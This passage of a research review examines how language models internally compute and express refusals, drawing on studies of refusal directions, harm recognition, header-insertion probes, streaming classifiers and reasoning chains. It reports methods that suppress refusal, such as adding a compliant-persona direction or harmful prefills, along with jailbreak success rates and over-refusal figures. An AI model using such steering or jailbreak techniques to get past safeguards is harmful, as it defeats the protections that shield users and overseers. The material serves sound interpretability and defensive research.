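So one direction can still control most refusals if it comes from varied enough examples. To see what the directions share, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They found a few features common to many kinds of refusal, and many others tied to particular topics or styles.

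### What activates the direction

In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) looked for the features in earlier layers that produce the refusal signal. In Gemma-2-2b, they measured this signal in layer 15 at the last position of the prompt, then calculated which changes in layer 5 would increase it most. They used a sparse autoencoder to translate those changes into features with readable labels.

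For the request "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", which the model normally answers, the most influential feature was one for sexual content. Strengthening it made the model refuse on the grounds that sexually explicit content went against its guidelines. For a question about testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, strengthening a feature for infectious disease also made the model refuse, this time citing a potentially dangerous pathogen. In both cases the stated reason matched the cause, unlike in the yoga example.

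The researchers strengthened these features only at positions in the prompt, not in the response. A change in how the model represents a request can therefore be enough to make it refuse. But they studied only three prompts, which they wrote to be near the border between refusal and compliance. A model's response to an ordinary request might be much harder to change.

### Recognising harm is not yet refusing

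A model could recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by comparing the last token of the user's instruction with the last template token before the response. They chose these positions because deleting the template tokens between them made models refuse far fewer harmful instructions.

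The useful cases were those in which a model mistakenly answered a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. At the end of the instruction, the activations for these cases grouped by harmfulness, so those for a harmful instruction that the model answered resembled those for other harmful instructions. At the end of the template, the activations grouped by whether the model answered or refused, so those for the same instruction resembled those for harmless instructions that the model answered. This held in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

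Grouping alone can't show what the later position represents, because the model's assessment of harm might have changed between the two positions. The researchers therefore added a question to each harmless instruction, asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". A direction that represented only refusal would be unlikely to cause that change.

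Pushing along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the model's judgment of harm had not changed. This half of the test is weaker because a push towards refusing would favour "No" whatever the model's judgment.

The studies disagree on whether stronger recognition of harm leads to refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that pushing harmless instructions along the harmfulness direction also made models refuse them. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), amplifying a recognition direction made models interpret ambiguous prompts as harmful but did not make them refuse more often. The two studies may have isolated different directions, since a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests can easily include part of what triggers a refusal.

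The same gap appears outside safety. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) examined unanswerable questions, such as impossible mathematics problems. Across 11 models, the direction for recognising such questions was almost perpendicular to the safety refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.087. The models almost never gave a standard refusal to these questions, even when their activations showed that something was wrong.

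The distinction matters because a model that fails to recognise harm needs to learn about more kinds of harmful request, but more examples may not help a model that recognises the harm and answers anyway. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) left the harmfulness signal strong but suppressed the refusal signal. *HARC* (2026) likewise traces jailbreaks to the suppression of these signals before the response begins.

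A monitor can use the harmfulness signal even when the model does not act on it. In Qwen2, a classifier based on this signal caught 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect harmful content. The signal also changed little after fine-tuning that taught the models to comply with harmful requests.

### From attention to refusal words

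Each layer of a model has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's activations separately. Both add their output to the activations passed to the next layer. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) measured what each part contributes to refusal in 18 pairs of base and aligned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

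They trained probes on the output of each part to tell harmful from harmless prompts. To measure refusal, they calculated which tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that point, and scored the result as

S = ln [ P(refusal words) / P(compliance words) ]

If an MLP changes the ratio from 1:4 to 4:1, it raises S by ln 16, or about 2.8. The researchers compared these changes on harmful and harmless prompts, so a part that made refusal words more likely for every prompt would score zero.

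On average across layers, probes detected harmfulness better from attention than from MLPs in all 36 models, especially in the early layers. The aligned models were not systematically better than the base models on this measure. But the MLPs contributed more to refusal in the aligned model in all 18 pairs, and the median share of that contribution from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% in the base models to 64% in the aligned ones. Base models can already distinguish harmful requests, so safety training seems mostly to teach them to act on the distinction.

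The researchers measured aligned models at the end of the chat template and base models at the end of the plain text, so the format could explain part of the change. When they checked six pairs with the same input and position, the MLPs' contribution still rose in all six, though its distribution over the layers varied. The MLPs contribute mostly in late layers, which agrees with what Howard and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B. In their 17 refusals, the word that begins the actual refusal, such as "cannot", was never the top prediction at layer 18, but it was in 10 cases by layer 22 and in 15 by the last layer.

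Weng and colleagues used pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to test whether attention and the MLPs form a pathway. They copied some attention outputs from the model's run on the harmful prompt into its run on the harmless one, only at the last position before the response. In a further run, they also reset some later MLP outputs to their original values. The table shows how many of 100 harmless prompts each model refused with written reasoning switched off.

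| Model | No change | Attention copied | Attention copied, later MLPs reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In three of the four models, the copied signal caused refusals, and resetting the MLPs prevented most of them. Getting the models to answer harmful requests was harder. Copying attention outputs from harmless prompts into harmful ones raised the number answered from 4 to 22 in Gemma, but only from 8 to 10 in Llama.

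The pathway isn't confined to a few layers. Resetting a random set of later MLPs in Gemma blocked 73.5% of the effect on the refusal score in the harmless prompts, nearly as much as the 82.3% blocked by the set the researchers had chosen. The choice mattered more in Qwen3-8B, where the random set blocked 30.4% and the chosen set blocked 65.4%.

Weng and colleagues also used the two signals to decide, before the first token, whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both to the prompt. With this method, the average success rate across eight models fell from 96% to 35% for jailbreaks that had mostly worked before, and the average refusal rate fell from 89% to 56% for harmless prompts that the models had mostly refused. Choosing reminders by either signal alone gave worse results overall, which supports treating recognition and refusal as separate steps.

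### A persona that blocks refusal

Adding a direction for a compliant persona can block a refusal signal after the model has computed it. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed this direction from the difference between instructions to be compliant and instructions to be the opposite. Adding it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, reduced the model's refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell less, from 69.0% to 31.9%.

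Only 42.2% of Llama's responses bypassed refusal coherently, while 56.2% were degenerate and often incoherent, so the model did not simply start complying. The cosine similarity between the persona direction and the refusal direction was −0.18, far from the −1 of an exact reversal.

To find out where the persona acts, the researchers tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction at different layers. The refusal rate reached only 2.6% when they added it at layer 14, but 42.8% at layer 22 and 65.5% at layers 22 and 24 together. They conclude that the persona controls whether the model expresses a refusal, rather than whether it computes one.

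This conclusion follows partly from the experiment's design. The researchers added the persona direction at layer 20, so it could not have affected any earlier layer. A persona that arises from an ordinary prompt might act sooner. Removing the direction at layer 20 brought refusal back to 96.8%, but this only undid the change where it was made. Removing it two layers later was a more informative test, and it still restored refusal to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left the rate at 1.6%. A refusal signal early in the network therefore doesn't guarantee a refusal, though the experiment can't show how often personas block refusals in normal use.

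### How the training method changes refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether different ways of teaching refusal produce different mechanisms. They took the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on answers preceded by reasoning about whether the request was safe, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

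In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the one from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the direction was strongest in the middle layers after ordinary fine-tuning or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

The researchers then swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts to find which components affected refusal. In Llama, the most influential component after ordinary fine-tuning was an attention head that worked against refusal, while MLPs mattered more after the other two methods. In Qwen, MLPs had the most influence after all three. The pathway Weng and colleagues describe is therefore a broad tendency, and the most influential components depend on the model and its training.

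Models with these different mechanisms also behaved differently. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that includes jailbreaks, and the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the models refused.

| Training | Llama: harmful / over-refusal | Gemma: harmful / over-refusal | Qwen: harmful / over-refusal |
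|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| With reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced the most harmful answers and the most over-refusal in every model. ORPO produced the fewest harmful answers, while training with reasoning led to less over-refusal in Gemma and Qwen. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the ORPO training set had 11,179 examples and the others started from 20,000. Results also varied between two runs of the same Gemma model, with 7% of 256 harmless prompts changing from refusal to compliance.

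Nguyen and colleagues recommend distributing refusal across the network's components rather than concentrating it in a few. This is different from distributing it over the tokens of a response. A model could use hundreds of components to compute a refusal and still compute it entirely at the first token.

### Is refusal fixed while the model reads the prompt?

In one sense, the decision to refuse is always made before the first token, because the prompt and the sampling settings determine *q*(0), the probability at that point that the response will be a refusal. That claim is interesting only if *q*(0) is usually close to 0 or 1 and the model's state at that point largely determines whether it refuses.

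Predicting a refusal is weak evidence for the second part, because the predictor may be using clues in the prompt that have little to do with the model's own processing. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested this with factual questions that models either declined or answered wrongly. Probes on the last activations of the prompt beat the best predictor based on features of the question by 16.3 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 in Qwen3-1.7B. In Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was only 2.2 points, which was within the noise.

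Interventions give better evidence, but it matters which positions they change:

| Study | Where the change was made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Prompt and response | Controlled refusal in both directions |
| Zhong and Li | Prompt and response | Suppressed refusal |
| Lee and colleagues | All of the prompt | Caused refusal in borderline cases |
| Weng and colleagues | Last position of the prompt | Caused refusal in three of four models |
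| Kazei | Once, before the first token | Caused refusal openings, many of which did not become refusals |
| *Decided Upstream, Written Late* | One pass, or every generated token | Restored refusal only when repeated |

The experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Weng and colleagues support the claim, since a change before the first word altered the finished response. But that change may have kept influencing the response as the model wrote it, because attention lets every later token draw on the activations of the altered prompt.

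Kazei shows that a response can begin like a refusal without becoming one. In Qwen3-1.7B, a single push to the activations made every response begin like a refusal, usually with "As", but only about a third became refusals. Supplying the same opening without changing the activations gave the same result, so the push seems to have done little more than choose the first token. In Gemma, 87% of the openings became refusals after a strong push and 30–40% after a weaker one. These were refusals to answer factual questions, and "As" leaves much more room for an answer than "I cannot" does, so refusals of harmful requests may be more stable.

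*Decided Upstream, Written Late* is the clearest evidence against the claim, because the added harm signal restored refusal only when the researchers renewed it at every token. This disturbed only 4% of harmless requests. But the researchers were restoring a refusal that the model would not otherwise have produced, which may take more intervention than maintaining one that is already likely.

For most plainly harmful requests, then, the prompt makes refusal very likely, but the model still has to write the refusal token by token. A more direct test would alter only the prompt's activations in some runs and only the response's activations in others, measuring *q* at several depths in every run.

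## Can a model still refuse once it has begun to comply?

A model can refuse after it has begun to comply, but it rarely does so unaided. Howard and colleagues found 31 such cases among thousands of refusals. In 29 of them, the model declined before giving any of the requested content, and in the other two it gave part of it first. The count may miss some late refusals, because responses stopped at 128 tokens and the researchers looked only at responses that automatic judges had labelled as refusals.

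### Refusing at the end of a sentence

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a jailbreak that disguised the subject of a dangerous request. Claude 3.5 Haiku began to give instructions before it refused. The researchers studied this with circuit tracing, which breaks a model's computation into features that people can interpret and follows how those features influence one another and the next word.

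Features that promote grammar and consistency pushed the model to finish the sentence it had started, even after it had detected that it should refuse. It refused only after completing that sentence, and began the next one with "However, I cannot". *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this order holds more generally, with harmful text appearing mostly before the end of a sentence and refusals mostly after it.

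The same pressure can also keep a refusal going. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, asked Haiku a harmless question about how to detect a bomb, with "bomb" spelled out in separate letters. The model began "I do not provide" and then declined to give advice about creating explosives, although the question was about detecting them. When they suppressed the features for refusing, the model wrote "bomb detection" instead. They suggest that the opening words committed the model to naming something it would refuse, but they describe the work as preliminary.

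Reaching the end of a sentence can't be enough to cause a refusal. A harmful prefill of 500 tokens normally contains many sentence endings, yet Gemma 2 9B almost never refused in the 50 tokens after such a prefill. Haiku's case was also unusual because the disguise kept the model from recognising the request at first, which partly explains why it refused late. This is a single example, and Anthropic warns that circuit tracing captures only a fraction of a model's computation.

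### Inserting the header again

The end of a turn is a stronger break than the end of a sentence. *Any-Depth Alignment* inserts the assistant header partway through a response, which returns the model to the position where it normally starts a reply and where training has taught it to refuse. The paper uses the header in two ways.

The first is a trial continuation:

1. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software copies the current state of the response.
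2. It adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens.
3. If these contain a refusal, the software gives the user the refusal and ends the response. Otherwise it throws the copy away and continues the original.

This needs no training, but it can add 20 tokens of writing for every 100 in the response.

The second method replaces the trial with a linear probe. The software again adds the header to a copy, but only reads the activations at one header token in one layer. If *h* is this list of activations, the probe computes

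P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from labelled examples. If the probe classifies the text as harmful, the software ends the response. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the response is. A separate classifier that reads the whole text took nearly 500 milliseconds for 10,000 tokens.

The researchers trained the probes on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations. They cut each response to 500 tokens and recorded activations every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 examples. On new examples, the probes were more than 99.5% accurate in every model family tested, while labeling every example harmless would have been about 67% accurate. Probes on the latest ordinary token of the response did substantially worse in every family.

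Of the inserted tokens, the word "assistant" often worked best, and other header tokens also gave a much clearer signal than a newline did. A break in the text therefore doesn't explain the whole effect.

### Results deep in a response

The probe caught nearly all harmful answers at every depth up to 2,500 tokens, five times the length of its training examples. How well the trial continuation worked depended more on the model. The researchers had no access to Claude Sonnet 4's activations, so they tested only the trial continuation on it. The model's refusal rate stayed at 90% or above at every depth with the header, but fell to between 0% and 15% without it as prefills grew longer.

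The table compares several checks on Gemma 2 9B. The harmful answers come from four test sets, and the harmless ones from seven standard benchmarks and XSTest, which here consists of harmless requests containing alarming words. "Self-questioning" means asking the model whether its previous response was harmful. Llama Guard 4 is a separate classifier.

| Check | Harmful answers refused or stopped after 500 tokens | Harmless answers refused or stopped: standard benchmarks | Harmless answers refused or stopped: XSTest |
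|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 0–1.5% | 14.0% |
| Trial continuation | 79.2–93.6% | 0–0.6% | 6.2% |
| Header probe | 99.7–100% | 0–1.8% | 0.4% |
| Self-questioning | 95.0–99.2% | 0.1–3.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0–94.9% | 0.1–13.2% | 1.3% |

The low over-refusal figures for the two header methods count only false alarms from the checks. Neither method can undo a refusal the model has already made, so a user of Gemma with the header probe would still get most of the refusals behind the model's own 14% refusal rate on XSTest.

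Repeated checks could cause many false alarms. If each check wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless text and the errors were independent, a harmless response with 20 checks would have a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.995^20). The measured rates are much lower, so the errors must be rarer than 0.5% per check or concentrated in a few responses.

The researchers also tried four automated jailbreaks, which rewrite the prompt but let the model write its own response. The table shows their average success rate on 50 harmful requests, with a check every 25 tokens.

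| Model | No check | Trial continuation | Header probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

Ministral's activations at the header reveal harm about as clearly as Llama's, but when Ministral continues writing from the header, it often fails to refuse. The gap between recognising harm and refusing therefore also exists partway through a response. These figures slightly overstate how well both methods work, because an attack counts as stopped if any check catches it, even though the user may already have received some harmful text by then.

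Further training can weaken the probe against jailbreaks. After 500 steps of training on harmless instructions, one of the automated jailbreaks got past it in 50% of attempts on Gemma, up from 2% before. With 100 tokens supplied, however, the probe still caught more than 99% of harmful answers after 1,000 steps.

Another doubt is that the probe could have learned to recognise one model's style as well as harm. All the harmful text used to train it came from the same fine-tuned GPT model as the harmful prefills in the tests, while the harmless text came from other sources. Style can't explain all the results, since the probe also caught harmful text that the tested models wrote under jailbreaks, and the trial continuation doesn't use a probe. But the near-perfect scores on prefills probably overstate how well the probe would do on harmful text from an unfamiliar source.

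### Does the header reveal a judgement or prompt one?

A model might represent its response as harmful the whole time it is writing, in which case the header only makes that representation easier to read. Or the header might cause the model to make an assessment it would not otherwise have made. The researchers lean towards the first view, and describe the header as unlocking an assessment the model already has.

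One of the paper's experiments suggests that the refusal signal, at least, first appears at the inserted header. It tracked seven features linked to refusal while Gemma 2 processed a harmful response. The features were almost inactive during the harmful text, then became strongly active on the header. The experiment used only one prompt, and the tool for finding the features came from the base version of Gemma 2 rather than the chat version.

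A model may still recognise harm after its refusal signal fades. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) uses a probe to read the first few tokens a model writes after a standard prefill, and finds that the probe detects harmful output through different activations from those that control refusal. Other monitors also read ordinary tokens, but combine several of them. The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) average their scores over neighbouring tokens, because a single token can score high by chance. The monitor in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reads every layer at every token and uses a small network to carry information forward from earlier tokens.

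The poor results for ordinary tokens in *Any-Depth Alignment* may therefore come from reading one token at a time. That token might be a comma or "the", and its activations mainly help to predict the next word. The header token can draw on all the earlier text through attention, and it comes at the point where the model has learned to either answer or refuse. The model probably carries information about harm spread across many tokens as it writes, and doesn't decide whether to refuse until it reaches the header.

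The effect of depth fits this account. At depth zero, where the only header is the normal one after the prompt, harmful and harmless conversations overlapped on a two-dimensional map of Llama-3.1-8B's activations. They moved apart as the response grew, so the header's signal must depend on the response and can't just repeat an earlier assessment of the prompt. However, a longer response also gives a probe more evidence of who wrote it, so style could explain some of the separation.

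A more direct experiment would block the header's attention to parts of the text. If the probe still worked when the header could attend only to the last few tokens before it, those tokens would have to contain a summary of the harm. If the probe worked only when the header had access to the whole response, the model would be combining the evidence at the header.

### A harm signal that has to be renewed

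*Decided Upstream, Written Late* tried to restore refusal without inserting any text in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain many alternative MLPs, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Like many multilingual models, it sometimes answers a harmful request in one language but refuses the same request in another.

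The model seemed to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in all six languages tested. At layer 11, the directions separating the two (the harm directions) had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. But the change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, and largest in the last layers.

When the researchers added the harm direction in a single pass, it made refusal words more probable, but the effect faded over several layers. Refusal words became about 5.5 times as probable at layer 10, where the researchers added the direction. They were still about 5 times as probable at layer 12, but only 1.9 times at layer 14, and the effect was gone by the output.

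Renewing it at every token restored refusal for 65% of harmful prompts that the model had previously answered (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%), compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same size. The effect also depended on the layer:

| Layer where the signal was added | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|
| 5 | 87% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 12 | 47% |
| 14 | 29% |

Layer 10 gave 80% in this comparison and 65% in the main result, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the decline after layer 10 is much larger than that difference, and it suggests that the signal has to arrive early enough for later layers to use it.

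The single-pass test measured the probability of refusal words at one position, while the repeated test measured whether the finished response was a refusal. In the single-pass test, that probability was practically zero both with and without the signal. A reasoning model often wouldn't write a refusal word next anyway, because it writes out its reasoning first. The failure at one position therefore doesn't show that a brief signal could never affect the finished response.

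Attention in the last layer worked against refusal. Halving its output restored refusal for 54% of the harmful prompts and disturbed only 1 of 35 harmless ones. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by 9%. In these cases the model already had much of what it needed to refuse, but a later part of the network suppressed the refusal.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about whether a model can still refuse once it has begun to comply. The researchers added the harm signal from the first generated token, so they didn't test whether it would work after 200 tokens of a harmful answer. They tested the need for repetition in only one model. A second mixture-of-experts model had a similar arrangement of components that promote and oppose refusal, but they didn't repeat the generation experiment on it.

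### When random sampling leads away from a refusal

A model can also start to comply by chance. At a high temperature, sampling selects unlikely tokens more often, and one of them may lead to a compliant response where greedy decoding would have produced a refusal. Howard and colleagues developed refusal-gated decoding to prevent this.

The model first writes greedily, and after every token the software compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. If the model writes "Sure", which matches none of them, the software discards the text and samples a new response at the high temperature. If the model writes "I", which could begin "I'm sorry", it continues greedily. If the text still matches at the end, the user gets the greedy refusal. Because the software discards all other greedy text, the check does not change how the model samples the high-temperature responses.

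The researchers tested seven models on 2,650 prompts. At a temperature of 2.0, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the refusals that the models gave under greedy decoding, and the new method preserved 98.3%. The difference is larger when a user tries repeatedly. With ten ordinary samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent response that wasn't a refusal. The new method reduced this to between 1.5% and 11.9%. It added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for prompts that the model didn't refuse.

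The method prevents accidental compliance but doesn't help a model recover from it. It can't prevent compliance if the greedy response complies, and it preserves greedy refusals of harmless requests. A response that opens with an offer to help and then declines fails the check, so the software samples again. For the 31 prompts where this happened, 104 of 310 new samples at a temperature of 2.0 were coherent responses that didn't refuse.

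The ordinary samples also show what follows when a model happens to begin a response without its usual opening. The table covers Qwen2.5-7B's responses to harmful prompts that it refused under greedy decoding.

| Sampled response | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock opening | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in another form | 23.1% | 45.2% |
| Coherent response that didn't refuse | 4.3% | 6.2% |
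| Incoherent or unclear | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The stock opening became much less common, but compliance barely increased. At the higher temperature, only about 12% of responses without a stock opening were coherent and didn't refuse. When the model writes its own opening, it can usually refuse in another way. This is further evidence that harmful prefills work largely because of what they add to the response, not just because they remove "I cannot".

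Refusals worded differently from the greedy refusal may still be weaker internally. In Qwen2.5-7B, samples that repeated the first four tokens of the greedy refusal activated a feature associated with refusal at 56% of those positions, compared with 26% for samples with a different recognised refusal opening.

A classifier applied to the last token of the prompt could predict refusals under greedy decoding almost perfectly, with scores of 0.992 to 0.996 out of 1, before the model had written "sorry" or "cannot". Howard and colleagues warn that the late layers at which these words become the top prediction do not show where the model decides to refuse.

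### Stopping the text from outside

A harmful response that ends early may have been stopped by software outside the model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate classifier that labels each token of another model's response as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial as it is generated. If the classifier finds unsafe text, the surrounding software can interrupt the response, even if the model writing it hasn't detected the harm or begun to refuse.

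A classifier that runs while the model is responding has more information than one that sees only the prompt. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) explains that a prompt classifier has to reject every request that could lead any model to produce harm, even if the model in use would have answered safely. Waiting for the full response avoids this, but by then the model has already written any harmful text. Stopping the response partway is a compromise, although users who see the text as it is generated may still read some of the harmful part.

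The header methods combine the model's own refusal with a stop imposed from outside. In a trial continuation, the model writes the refusal, but outside software chooses when to insert the header and replaces the original response. With the header probe, the model supplies only its activations. The probe classifies them using labels that researchers chose to define harm, and software ends the text. The "refusal rate" of nearly 100% in *Any-Depth Alignment* is therefore a detection rate.

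Neither method changes how the model behaves on its own. After a long harmful prefill, the model's own *q* stays close to 0. The combined system almost always stops the response, but users of open-weight models can remove the checks.

Commercial services can combine both kinds of refusal. Anthropic's developer guide, *Handle streaming refusals*, describes them separately. When a classifier stops a response from Claude 4 or a later model, the developer's software receives a code giving "refusal" as the reason. When Claude itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. Counting only the codes, or only phrases such as "I cannot", would therefore miss one kind of refusal.

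After a classifier stops a response, Anthropic's guide tells developers to remove or rephrase the message that triggered the classifier, or to clear the conversation, because continuing with the conversation unchanged will lead to more refusals. The guide has no such instruction for refusals that the model writes itself.

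## Where do reasoning models decide?

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought (or "chain") before it replies, so it can decide to refuse after it has started writing. The model works through the request in the chain, which special tokens separate from the reply. Every token of the reply can depend on the whole chain. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" may be the first thing a user reads, even though it comes hundreds of tokens into the model's output.

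The prompt may already settle whether a reasoning model refuses, in which case the chain of thought doesn't change the outcome. Otherwise, the outcome depends on something in the chain or on the switch from the chain to the reply.

### How much depends on the chain

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured the chain's influence in four open models. Three learned to reason through distillation, which means imitating a larger model's output. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning and was also trained to reason about safety rules. The researchers collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five test sets and added 500 borderline prompts for this experiment. Each model wrote five chains per prompt and five replies per chain. An automatic judge, which saw only the prompt and the reply, scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific and convincing compliance.

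The researchers illustrate their measure with a hypothetical prompt that has two reasoning chains. Every reply after the first chain scores 0, and every reply after the second scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the replies but 0 within each chain, so the score depends entirely on which chain the model wrote.

Some real prompts came very close to this. When the distilled Llama model received a request about identity theft and stolen credit cards, two of its five chains led to full compliance in all ten replies sampled from each, and the other three led to refusal in all ten. The table gives the averages over all prompts.

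| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, all replies to a prompt | Standard deviation, replies to one chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages can exaggerate the chain's influence. Suppose the chain makes no difference and one of a prompt's 25 replies complies. The standard deviation over all 25 is 0.196. Within chains, it is 0.4 for the chain with that reply and 0 for the other four, an average of 0.08. A fall of about half, as in the first three models, is therefore weak evidence by itself. Prompts like the one about identity theft are much stronger evidence, because replies would almost never divide so neatly between chains by chance. Chance also can't explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B, where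 the variation within chains almost disappeared.

The measure doesn't show where in the chain the outcome is settled. A complete chain often ends by stating its conclusion, as when GPT-OSS-20B ended one with "Must refuse". Low variation also doesn't show that the chain has no effect on the outcome, since five different chains may all reach the same conclusion for good reasons.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal in the same distilled Llama model depends on both the model's activations and the text of its chain of thought.

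### Resampling sentence by sentence

To find where the outcome becomes settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut reasoning chains off after the first sentence, the second and so on. From each cut, they had the model finish the chain and write a reply, ten times over. If the ten replies disagree after one sentence but agree after the next, that next sentence is a turning point.

They applied this method only to prompts where the chain clearly mattered, meaning that the standard deviation was at least 0.43 across all replies and at most 0.03 within chains. They sampled 32 such prompts for each of two models.

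In the distilled Llama model, most of the variation disappeared early in the chain, often after the first sentence. The researchers then supplied opening sentences from these chains and generated 15 completions from each. For the identity theft request, an opening with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" led to an average score of 0.98, while one with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" led to refusal every time.

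The same openings had similar effects on the distilled Qwen model, with average scores of 1.00 and 0.13. Both models were trained to imitate reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1, so they may have learned the same associations from it. However, the researchers didn't test DeepSeek-R1 itself.

In their other examples, the model tends to refuse when the opening describes the request as coming from somebody else, and to comply when the opening treats it as the model's own task. For a request to build a hoax website, openings with "the user is asking me" always led to refusal, while "I need to create a hoax website" led to an average score of 0.60. This distinction has little to do with the harm involved, so it would be odd to call it deliberation. Refusal in these models is shallow, much as it is in an ordinary chat model, except that it depends on the start of the chain of thought.

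In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation fell more gradually over the chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a model to imitate deliberation without gaining its full function, whereas reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that works. They note that the two models also differ in size. The prompts differed too. GPT-OSS-20B consistently refuses most plainly harmful requests, so the prompts it refused only some of the time included milder ones, such as a request for a post arguing against surrogacy. Any model may take longer to decide on a borderline request.

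### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion about reasoning models in general in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning on thousands of prompts. Most of the harmful prompts were jailbreaks, and most of the harmless ones resembled harmful requests. They used a vote among four safety classifiers to determine whether each final reply was a refusal.

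The researchers trained a probe to predict refusal from the last layer's activations at the first token of the chain of thought. Its AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across models. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliant reply, so 0.5 is chance. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on refusals and on compliant replies, was 76% to 88%. A classifier that saw only the word at that position did little better than chance, so the information was in the activations rather than in the choice of word.

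In probes at earlier positions, the signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end. Activations from the two outcomes became harder to separate after the chain began, then easier again as it ended. The distilled Llama model showed this pattern too. The model may not have become undecided mid-chain, since probes tend to do worse on ordinary tokens in the middle of a text.

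Next, the researchers cut chains off at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length and sampled eight final replies from each cut. If a fraction *q* of the replies are refusals, their measure of disagreement is

4*q*(1 − *q*)

This is 0 when all the replies agree and 1 when they split evenly. With eight replies, outcomes decided by a fair coin would average 0.875. In all four models, the average was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the chain, and it fell further with longer beginnings. An average of 0.2 could mean that about 6% of replies went against the majority after every beginning, or that 23% of the beginnings left the outcome at even odds and the rest settled it completely.

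### Apparent changes of mind

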